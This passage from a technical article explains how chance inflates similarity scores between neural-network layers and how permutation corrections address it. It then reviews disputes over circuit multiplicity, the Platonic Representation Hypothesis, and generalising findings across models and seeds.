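Gröger and colleagues give a bound on how much luck can add. Suppose that every pair's chance scores have the same mean μ, and that high scores become rare at least as fast as exp(−t²/2σ²), where t is the distance above the mean and σ measures the spread. The probability that any of M pairs exceeds μ + t is then at most M times this quantity. That limit only drops below 1 once t passes σ√(2 ln M), and it falls quickly from there, so the expected maximum cannot be much higher:

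expected maximum ≤ μ + σ[√(2 ln M) + 1/√(2 ln M)].

The inflation therefore grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

| Layers in each model | Pairs | Bound, in σ above the mean | Independent normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 144 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Because the growth is this slow, most of the problem is already present in small models. With 30 prompts, chance RSA scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.10, depending on how much some prompts stand out. The best of 1,024 independent pairs would then average about 0.16 with the smaller standard deviation and 0.31 with the larger. An RSA of 0.30, which looked convincing for a single pair, could therefore be a typical chance result for the best pair.

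The bound holds whether or not the pairs are independent, but correlated layers usually keep the inflation well below it. Each layer of a language model changes the previous layer's output only a little, so a chance match between layers 10 and 20 will probably appear between layers 11 and 21 too. If all the layers were identical, there would be no inflation. If 1,024 pairs varied like 50 independent ones, the expected maximum would be 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

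The assumption of a common mean is less likely to hold, because the chance level of CKA depends on effective dimension, which differs between layers. With 100 items, the chance level is 0.20 for two layers with an effective dimension of 20 and 0.02 for two layers with an effective dimension of 2. Searching for the highest CKA therefore favours layers with a high chance level.

### One shuffle for all layers

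Since nobody knows how many independent comparisons the layers amount to, it is better to estimate the inflation by shuffling. The *max-statistic correction*, which Gröger and colleagues trace to a 1993 procedure by Westfall and Young, repeats the search on shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the items once and apply this same shuffle to every layer of model B.
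3. Recompute all the scores and again keep only the highest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps K times.

The formulas for the p-value and the calibrated score stay the same but now use the maxima. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and explains that all layers need a common shuffle because it breaks the match between the models but keeps the items aligned across each model's layers.

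In the four-word example, the original layer of model B has an RSA of 0.43 with model A, and eight of the 24 orderings score at least as high, so p = 0.33. Suppose B has a second layer in which "dog" and "car" trade places, so that "cat" is grouped with "car". Its RSA with model A is −0.37, so the maximum across layers is still 0.43. But eight other orderings reach 0.43 through the second layer, and p rises to 16/24, or 0.67. If a third layer groups "cat" with "truck", the remaining eight orderings also reach 0.43, and p = 1.

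If the extra layers were instead exact copies of the first, searching them would leave p at 0.33. Shuffling each layer separately would give p = 0.70 in both cases, because it treats the layers as independent.

Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best also fails. An unrelated pair has a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold. With four independent pairs, the chance that at least one does so is 19%, and with 1,024 pairs, we should expect about 51 positive calibrated scores. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial models of 2 to 128 layers, each filled with independent random numbers and eight times as wide as the number of items. The highest raw CKA and the highest individually calibrated score both rose with the number of layers, but the score stayed stable when the maximum itself was calibrated. Real layers are correlated, so their maximum should rise less,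 but the expected number of false positives is the same.

The correction takes little computation for most scores. CKA, RSA and mKNN compute each layer's table of relations only once, and each shuffle reorders it. With 200 shuffles on an old graphics card, Gröger and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mKNN, or about 20 and 53 seconds for 1,024 pairs. Procrustes distance and canonical correlation analysis take much longer because they repeat part of the calculation after every shuffle.

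### A significant maximum is still too high

A max-statistic test can show that some pair of layers is similar, but the highest score is still an overestimate because it is partly due to luck. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured this overestimate in Mistral-7B. The study compared the model's representations of 169 demographic groups, such as young Democrats, with a table of how differently those groups answer real opinion surveys. It computed RSA at 1,089 locations, of which 1,024 were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

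When Robbani shuffled the groups, the 95th percentile of the best head's score was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the kind of group. All six observed maxima were significant, with p-values of at most 0.0155. Robbani then re-estimated the scores by choosing the head on three prompt templates and scoring it on a fourth, and separately by choosing it on half of the groups and scoring it on the other half.

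| Groups defined by | Best head's RSA | RSA on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The weakest result shrank by the largest proportion. Robbani found the choice of head stable for most kinds of groups. For religion and party, for example, the same head scored highest in 87 of 200 random splits. But Robbani calls the choice a lottery for race and religion. A paper that named the best head in that case would mostly be reporting noise, even though the maximum itself was significant.

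### Testing many hypotheses

The max-statistic correction suits a single claim, that at least one pair of layers matches. A researcher who compares five pairs of models and wants to say which of them are similar is making up to five claims, and needs a correction for multiple testing. Three are common. With m tests, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and let i be the position in that order:

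- *Bonferroni* accepts a result if p ≤ α/m.
- *Holm* compares the i-th p-value with α/(m − i + 1) and stops at the first failure.
- *Benjamini–Hochberg* finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m, and accepts that result and all those before it.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
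| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four of these results would count as significant. Three remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, two under Holm and one under Bonferroni. Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of any false positive to 5%, and Holm is never stricter, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni apart from simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results if the tests are independent or positively related. This guarantee is weaker, but it is sensible for a screen whose positive results will be tested again.

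These corrections work less well than the max-statistic when there are many layers. Bonferroni over 1,024 pairs requires p ≤ 0.00005, and a permutation test needs at least 20,479 shuffles to reach that. Bonferroni also does not account for the correlation between layers, so in the four-word example with three identical layers, it would raise p from 0.33 to 1. A study can need both kinds of correction. Gröger and colleagues, for example, used the max-statistic for the layers within each pair of models and Benjamini–Hochberg across the pairs.

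### Choices that nobody counts

Layers are easy to count, but researchers usually don't record their other choices. Suppose a researcher could reasonably use any of four prompt templates, three token positions, centred or uncentred vectors, 16-bit or 32-bit precision, and four similarity scores. That makes 192 analyses, or 196,608 scores across the 1,024 layer pairs. The researcher may run only a few of these analyses and still benefit from the flexibility by stopping when a result looks right.

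Some of these choices have large effects, as Huh and colleagues found with token position. In Robbani's study, averaging over four templates raised the best RSA outside the attention heads from 0.07 to 0.27 for race and religion. Centring the vectors by subtracting their mean raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when all kinds of groups were pooled, but lowered it within each of the three kinds that Robbani checked, so reporting only the pooled result could have made centring look like an improvement. Robbani attributed the pooled gain to differences in scale between kinds of groups and did not use centring.

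If all the variants are on a list, shuffling can correct for choosing among them, as it does for layers. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) describes such a method for regression models. It runs a resampling test on every plausible analysis and combines the results to test whether the effect is present in at least one. A version for similarity scores would apply each shuffle to every variant, put the resulting scores on a common scale, and keep the most extreme one. No such method can correct for variants the researcher tried but left off the list.

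### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The two most detailed recent studies of analytic variation concern circuits, and ask what it means when different analyses find different ones.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way. They would need to if circuits were to serve as legal documentation under the EU's AI Act. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to supply the right person's name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, how to disable them, and how to measure success, using only options from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short description of its main location in the network and its size.

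Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers. Holding the success measure fixed, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often (38.2%), so the search results are not purely random.

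In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the search method fixed and varied the input. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, with words drawn from one of four frequency bands or a mixture. Using three samples for each of these five conditions, the researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from different bands had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.37 in the largest model and 0.76 in the smallest, and in most models rarer words gave larger circuits. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

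The functional tests contradict that. Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all conditions shared and added those found for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

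The method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. In the six networks where they had confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule also did not help with the other.

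Mahale rejects the idea that the varying circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but almost all of this agreement would be expected from their accuracies alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.015. Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93% in the four larger models, but they did not correct it for chance. Their circuits were right 88 to 96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Agreement on individual examples therefore gives little support to interchangeability in either study, and Makou and colleagues' case for it depends on the transfer tests.

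The circuits in the two studies also differed greatly in quality. In the four larger models, every circuit that Makou and colleagues extracted for the copying task kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right on only about half of the prompts. These failures probably account for part of the 73.2%, but they cannot explain all of it, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. Most plausibly, changing the input under one good method mostly changes which of several working circuits it finds, while changing the method can change the explanation itself. Each study used a single model family and one or two simple tasks, so neither establishes how larger models behave.

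### What the remedies cost

A researcher can choose the layer on some items and compute the score on the others. This removes the selection bias but leaves fewer items for the test. If 30 prompts are split in half and no prompt stands out, a single RSA on the remaining 15 has to reach about 0.17 to be significant. The max-statistic test on all 30 would require about 0.19 if the 1,024 pairs were independent, and less if the layers are correlated. Splitting gains little power in a small study, and the layer chosen on 15 prompts may be the wrong one, but the estimate of similarity at the chosen layers is unbiased. Paraphrases of one fact have to stay in the same half, or the same chance patterns can appear in both halves.

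Researchers can fix their analysis before seeing the data without giving up any items. In a *preregistration*, they record their hypothesis, analysis and criteria for success with a date that others can check. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, first measured in GPT-2 small how much the effect of one attention head depends on another. They then preregistered two limits on the size of that dependence and repeated the measurement on 24 new prompts. The results met both limits in all eight templates. They still call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remained unresolved, and they label the part of their analysis that they devised afterwards.

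The drawback of preregistration is that a poor choice stays in the plan. Mahale's preregistered rule for choosing circuit size rejected over half of the combinations, and 52% of the remaining circuits came from one of the four success measures. The circuits also looked less stable than random ones in the planned comparison, but more stable when Mahale compared circuits of equal size. Mahale kept the plan and reported both results, so readers can see the problem.

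Reporting every variant takes more computing, which can be prohibitive for circuits. The 75 extractions by Makou and colleagues took about 736 GPU hours. It is usually easy for similarity scores, because changing the layer, centring or score only requires the saved activations, and a new template requires one more run of each prompt. The variants all use the same prompts and models, so they are not independent evidence, and agreement among 150 of 192 analyses does not amount to 150 successful replications. The share that agree also depends on which analyses are included, and a researcher can raise it by adding near-duplicates of one that gives the desired result.

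## Do models still converge once chance similarity is removed?

The fullest test of these methods so far is a dispute over whether AI models grow more alike as they improve. It began with Huh and colleagues' *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and better models are supposed to recover more of the world behind them.

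### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also worked out an idealised case, in which every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, and a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under mild conditions, the model ends up with representations in which

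inner product of a and b = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. A picture and its caption stand for the same event, so these probabilities are the same for both. The vision model and the language model would then agree on the distance between every pair of items.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and ran the captions through language models and the pictures through vision models. They computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16, where perfect agreement would be 1 and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment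 obscured by noise.

Better models are usually wider and deeper. Width and depth can both increase chance similarity, so some of the apparent convergence could be an artefact of size.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same number of Wikipedia pictures, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. They kept the maximum over layers but calibrated it with the max-statistic procedure. They then correlated each score with the language model's capability.

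| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

From this contrast they drew the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which says that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. Under this hypothesis, models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how near they place them. The evidence for the second part is that a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, while the reverse is not true.

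A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still positive. If the 12 language models were independent and the correlation were calculated across them, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, which includes both no trend and a strong one. The models come from only three families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Can calibration itself remove a trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the loss of the CKA trend could come from calibrating a maximum over layers. The threshold for the maximum depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, and these need not be the layers that match best. Suppose we compare a small and a large language model with the same vision model, at two depths, and ignore random scatter:

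| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA at middle layers (chance level) | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.55 (0.05) |
| CKA at last layers (chance level) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.45 (0.40) |
| Highest CKA | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Threshold for the highest CKA | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The best match is at the middle layers in both models, and it improves with size. If we calibrated the middle layers alone, the score would rise from 0.47 to 0.53. The calibrated maximum falls because the chance level of the last layers rises. The permutation test is still valid, since both maxima exceed their thresholds. But it would be a mistake to compare the calibrated maximum across sizes as a measure of how similar the models are.

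mKNN and debiased CKA avoid this problem because their chance levels are the same for every layer.

Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by examining four families of language models. Within each family, they measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models. These correlations aren't directly comparable with those of Gröger and colleagues, who mixed families and used capability instead of size.

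| Family (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration | Status of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1 billion) | 0.89 | −0.02 | Preregistered experiment, but the explanation came afterwards |
| LLaMA-1 (7 to 30 billion) | 0.68 | −0.85 | Recorded in advance, without a confirmatory test |
| OpenLLaMA (3 to 13 billion) | 0.88 | 0.18 | Recorded in advance, without a confirmatory test |
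| Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion) | 0.93 | 0.89 | Preregistered confirmatory test, which failed |

Before computing any score that involved the new models, they had used the features of the individual models to predict that the trend would drop by at least 0.10 for LLaMA-1. They preregistered the same prediction for Pythia, but the trend fell by only 0.04. Raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of Pythia's size, while the threshold rose by 0.0063.

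The failed prediction counts against the idea that calibrating a maximum generally destroys the trend, but less against the proposed mechanism, because the thresholds were as expected. Once the raw scores were known, the forecast thresholds gave a definite prediction for 352 of 357 comparisons between two Pythia models, and all 352 were correct. The theory can therefore be used to forecast the threshold, but whether a trend survives also depends on how fast the raw score grows.

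Shi and colleagues also expected the trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, as it would in the example above, but on LLaMA-1 it reversed again, to −0.88. A mismatch between the best-matched layers and the layers that set the threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation. The chance level of the best-matched layers probably rose too, in which case part of the raw trend was inflation, as Gröger and colleagues had argued.

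At layers chosen in advance, however, the CKA trend kept the same sign after calibration in all four families, both at mid depth and at the last layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That result used the preprocessing of Huh and colleagues, who cut off extreme activations and then scaled every vector to the same length. In a preregistered secondary analysis, Shi and colleagues skipped the first step, which many papers mention only in an appendix. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, with the average shuffled score subtracted, the CKA trend reversed from 0.70 to −1.00. The mKNN trend, which calibration had barely changed, also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

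### How near is a near neighbour?

*Back into Plato's Cave* challenges the evidence from neighbours. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, and with so few pictures to choose from, an item's nearest neighbours may have little to do with it. The study therefore kept the original items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap changed as follows:

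| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When k grew with the collection, at 1% of the items, the overlap remained stable. So the models agree on broad categories but mostly disagree about which items within a category are closest. According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, the "local" agreement that survived calibration is the same coarse similarity that CKA measures.

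A permutation test would not reveal this decline. With 15 million items, the chance level for k = 10 is less than one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance even though more than 99% of the neighbours differ.

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. As a collection grows, an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it, so the same score measures agreement over shorter distances. They measured the overlap between models' neighbours on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With each doubling, the overlap at k = 10 fell by about 33% for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and 1% for Pythia models that differed only in seed, compared with 50% for chance overlap. In a preregistered test with sentence encoders in place of language models, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were nearly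 stable when k was the same share of the set. They did not run a planned test of the theory behind this explanation, because every method for estimating the quantities it needed failed a preliminary check on artificial data.

The two accounts are less opposed than they seem, since *Back into Plato's Cave* also describes a fixed k as a finer test as the collection grows. But this effect of scale isn't enough to defend the claim that vision and language models are approaching one representation. Two models that arranged items identically would share all their neighbours at any scale, and pairs of models of the same kind come much closer to this than vision-language pairs do. In the larger collections, overlap at k = 1 fell by at most half for same-kind pairs and about fiftyfold for vision-language pairs.

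The trend with capability also depends on the size of the collection. Better language models had more overlap with DINOv2 among 1,024 items, but the trend disappeared among a million items with k = 10, and came back when k was 1% of the collection. It also weakened in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* evaluated 55 language models in the original set-up and tested whether a line fitted to the older ones predicted the alignment of recent, stronger ones. When the paper measured capability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line did worse than guessing the recent models' average. It did better with two measures closer to text prediction, where R² was 0.30 and 0.49. The vision model stayed fixed in this comparison and may itself limit alignment, although the trend levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

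Short captions might also explain the low agreement, because they leave out most of what a picture contains. The researchers therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand classes. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Calibrated CKA between vision and language models then reached 83 to 92% of its value between vision models, while RSA reached only 51 to 58%. CKA was higher because it depends mostly on a few high-variance directions. For one pair of models, the top three principal components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with these three components alone and 0.55 with all components. CKA can therefore be high between vision and language models even if it shows no trend with model size after calibration.

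### Does the agreement extend beyond neighbours?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global score that, like mKNN, ignores the size of distances. The score is based on each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and equals the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

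In the four-word example, both trees link "cat" with "dog" and "car" with "truck". Model A's tree then joins the two groups by linking "cat" with "car", while model B's tree links "dog" with "truck". Two of the three links in each tree match, so the score is 0.67.

After calibration, spanning-tree overlap and mKNN were both significant for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and spanning-tree overlap generally rose with capability. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to global structure. However, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs, so spanning-tree overlap may add little to mKNN.

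Shi and colleagues prove that the tree score must largely repeat nearest-neighbour overlap, because every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (when no distances are tied). Both shared links in the four-word example are of this kind, as were about 88% of the links that the two trees shared in the real models. Under a preregistered rule, the tree score counted as mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that two of the rule's conditions hold almost automatically.

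The 88% figure is also less damaging than it looks, because nearest-neighbour links make up 84 to 85% of each tree. Other links were roughly three quarters as likely to be shared as nearest-neighbour links, and their overlap was above chance in 93% of pairs at mid depth and in all pairs at the last layer. Models therefore agree somewhat beyond nearest neighbours, but nobody has shown that this agreement grows with model size. For BLOOMZ at the last layer, the trend was 0.57 with a corrected p-value of 0.23.

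The evidence on distances is stronger. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* kept the same neighbours and tree links but gave each shared one a weight of

exp(−|log(dᴬ/dᴮ)|/τ),

where dᴬ and dᴮ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.39 instead of 1. On average, the neighbour score then kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. With τ = 0.01, they kept about 6% each. Some decline is inevitable, because the weights can only lower the score. But the trend with capability also weakened significantly for both scores. This supports the Aristotelian claim that models agree more on who is near whom than on distances.

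Vision and language models differ in which distances are larger, as well as by how much. Shi and colleagues tested whether the mismatch could arise because two models put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. For 136 pairs, from 17 vision models and eight language models, they fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserved their order. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the difference.

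### One dispute, several standards of agreement

Shi and colleagues offer the *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* as a general account of these conflicts. They treat each score as a criterion for agreement and arrange the criteria by strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and so on every item's nearest neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neighbours and trees do not determine each other. A lattice is a mathematical structure that allows this branching. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree on one of the stronger criteria, but its main evidence comes from nearest neighbours, one of the weaker ones. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models without either making an error.

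That account is convincing for the choice of score, though it partly restates that different scores measure different things. The hypothesis also makes the riskier claim that training conditions, such as the objective, determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. Shi and colleagues proved versions of this claim for two very simple models, where most of their preregistered predictions held. Results from trained image networks contradicted several predictions. One prediction was that networks with two different training objectives would have the same order of distances, but in all 64 pairs even the neighbours differed.

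### Why significant similarity is not a trend

All 204 pairs of vision and language models had significant neighbour overlap in the calibrated tests, which leaves little doubt that the two kinds of model have something in common. But each test shuffled captions, so it could show only whether one vision model and one language model were related. If every pair had a calibrated score of exactly 0.10, all 204 could be significant without any convergence, because scores would not rise with capability. When *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* required nearly identical distances (τ = 0.0001), 90% of pairs still had significant neighbour scores, although the trend with capability had weakened.

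A test for convergence must check whether scores rise with model size or capability, so the relevant sample is the set of models. The sizes in a three-model family such as LLaMA-1 can be shuffled in only six ways, so, as Shi and colleagues note, the p-value for its trend cannot be below 1/6. Neither the trend of 0.68 before calibration nor the trend of −0.85 after it is therefore significant. More pictures would not help, because there would still be only three models. Width and depth also increase with size in these families, so even a significant trend wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

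The neighbour trend has better support than the CKA trend because it survives calibration across several families. But calibration removes only the part of a score that random matching would produce, and the trend is still sensitive to other choices. It reversed in BLOOMZ when the preprocessing changed, and it vanished at k = 10 with a larger collection of items. Whether the CKA trend survives calibration depends on the family and on how the researcher chooses the layers. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the maximum, three of the four families lost most or all of their trend, but a study of Pythia alone would have found that calibration makes almost no difference.

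## What can be concluded from a single model?

As the Pythia result shows, a finding from one model may not hold for others, however many prompts or pictures the study used. Suppose a score varies between models with a standard deviation of σ_model and between prompts with a standard deviation of σ_prompt. If a study tests M independent models on the same n prompts, its average estimates the average over all such models with a standard error of about

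√(σ²_model/M + σ²_prompt/n).

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between models (σ_model) and 0.50 between prompts (σ_prompt). With one model, the standard error is 0.14 for 30 prompts and 0.10 for 10,000. Adding more prompts can't bring it below 0.10. A bootstrap over the 10,000 prompts would give 0.005, which is correct for that model but twenty times too small for a claim about models in general. The researcher can't correct for this, because estimating σ_model requires at least two models.

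### Describing a case or generalising to a population

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which uses a sample to learn about a population. Trott argues that interpretability is mostly nomothetic, since researchers hope to find circuits that many models share, but they rarely say which population they mean. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and a claim could generalise over any of these. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, because most available models were built for unrelated commercial or research reasons.

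The narrowest population is all the models that one training recipe could produce with different seeds. If a share s of these models has some property, the chance that k independent runs all have it is sᵏ. When all k runs do have it, the 95% lower limit for s is therefore 0.05 to the power 1/k:

| Runs tested, all with the property | Lower limit for the share of runs that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
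| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 25 | 89% |

So we can conclude very little from a single model alone, even about the recipe used to train it. Background knowledge can justify a stronger conclusion. Trott suggests that a mechanism is more likely to recur if its function is defined in terms of tokens and clearly helps to predict text. A mechanism that tracks the previous token meets both conditions. A component that seems to represent religion and party membership meets neither as clearly, so finding it in one model is weaker evidence that other models have it.

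### Five ways for a mechanism to be the same

Generalising also requires a decision about what should recur. The exact address of a component won't do, because the order of the attention heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of its units. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- *Functional:* the components do the same job.
- *Positional:* they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
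- *Developmental:* they appear at the same point in training.
- *Relational:* they connect to other components in the same way, for example by always coming one layer after a certain type of head.
- *Configurational:* they correspond to the same geometric structure in the weights or activations.

Trott holds that two mechanisms must at least share a function to count as the same. Similarity scores such as RSA and CKA compare how two models' representations are arranged, so a high score doesn't show that the models use the shared structure for the same purpose.

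To try out the framework, Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head gives to token j when processing token i, its score for a sentence of T tokens is

R = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to T.

In a four-token sentence, shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8. Trott computed this score for every head in Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine seeds per size and 16 training checkpoints per seed. The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

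In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after about two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score, although larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The heads' position was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions agreed only loosely across sizes, with some tendency towards the middle layers.

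The developmental curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The shared onset is better evidence, but its timing is approximate because the number of training steps doubles between early checkpoints. The Pythia models also share a learning-rate schedule, which could synchronise their development. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that the heads have the same function.

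### A ladder of replication

A researcher can test how far a finding extends by changing progressively more about the model.

| Rung | What changes | What a successful replication rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Starting weights, and usually the order of the training text | An accident of one training run |
| Another size | Width and depth | A result that needs one particular size |
| Another family | Architecture, tokeniser, training recipe and some of the data | A peculiarity of one developer's models |
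| Another training corpus | The text itself | A regularity of one body of text |

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the reasoning behind the first rung. If a new seed is the smallest possible change, the similarity between seeds indicates the most we should expect after larger changes. An RSA of 0.50 between a Llama and a Qwen model is therefore close to the expected maximum if two seeds of the same model score 0.55, but far below it if they score 0.95. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) shows how to measure the similarity between seeds. For each of three training objectives, the researchers trained ten seeds and correlated the RDMs of all 45 pairs of runs at every layer.

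Researchers don't have to climb the rungs in order. Testing one model from each of several families changes the seed, the size and the design together. If the finding holds, it does so despite all three changes, but if it fails, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible. Families also tend to be trained on similar text, so agreement between them does not rule out an explanation based on which words occur together, and ruling that out requires a different corpus. For this last rung, Trott cites work that found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages.

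Retraining an analysis tool on the same model tests the tool's reliability but does not show what another model would contain. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations and found that many individual features rarely reappeared, although the unstable features were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear.

### What varies between seeds

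The classic study of random seeds is *The MultiBERTs* by Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), who trained 25 copies of BERT that differed in their starting weights and the order of the training text. They distinguish a claim about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from a claim about the procedure that produced it. They tested how well systems built on each copy worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and whether the systems' errors followed the gender balance of 60 occupations. Accuracy was nearly the same for all copies, at about 62.6%, but the correlation that measured gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Two researchers who each downloaded one copy could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about bias in BERT.

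Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing the bias by training on sentences with swapped pronouns. Training from scratch gave an average correlation of 0.19, while adding such training to existing copies gave 0.26. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The first p-value would have looked convincing, but it applies only to the 60 occupations tested.

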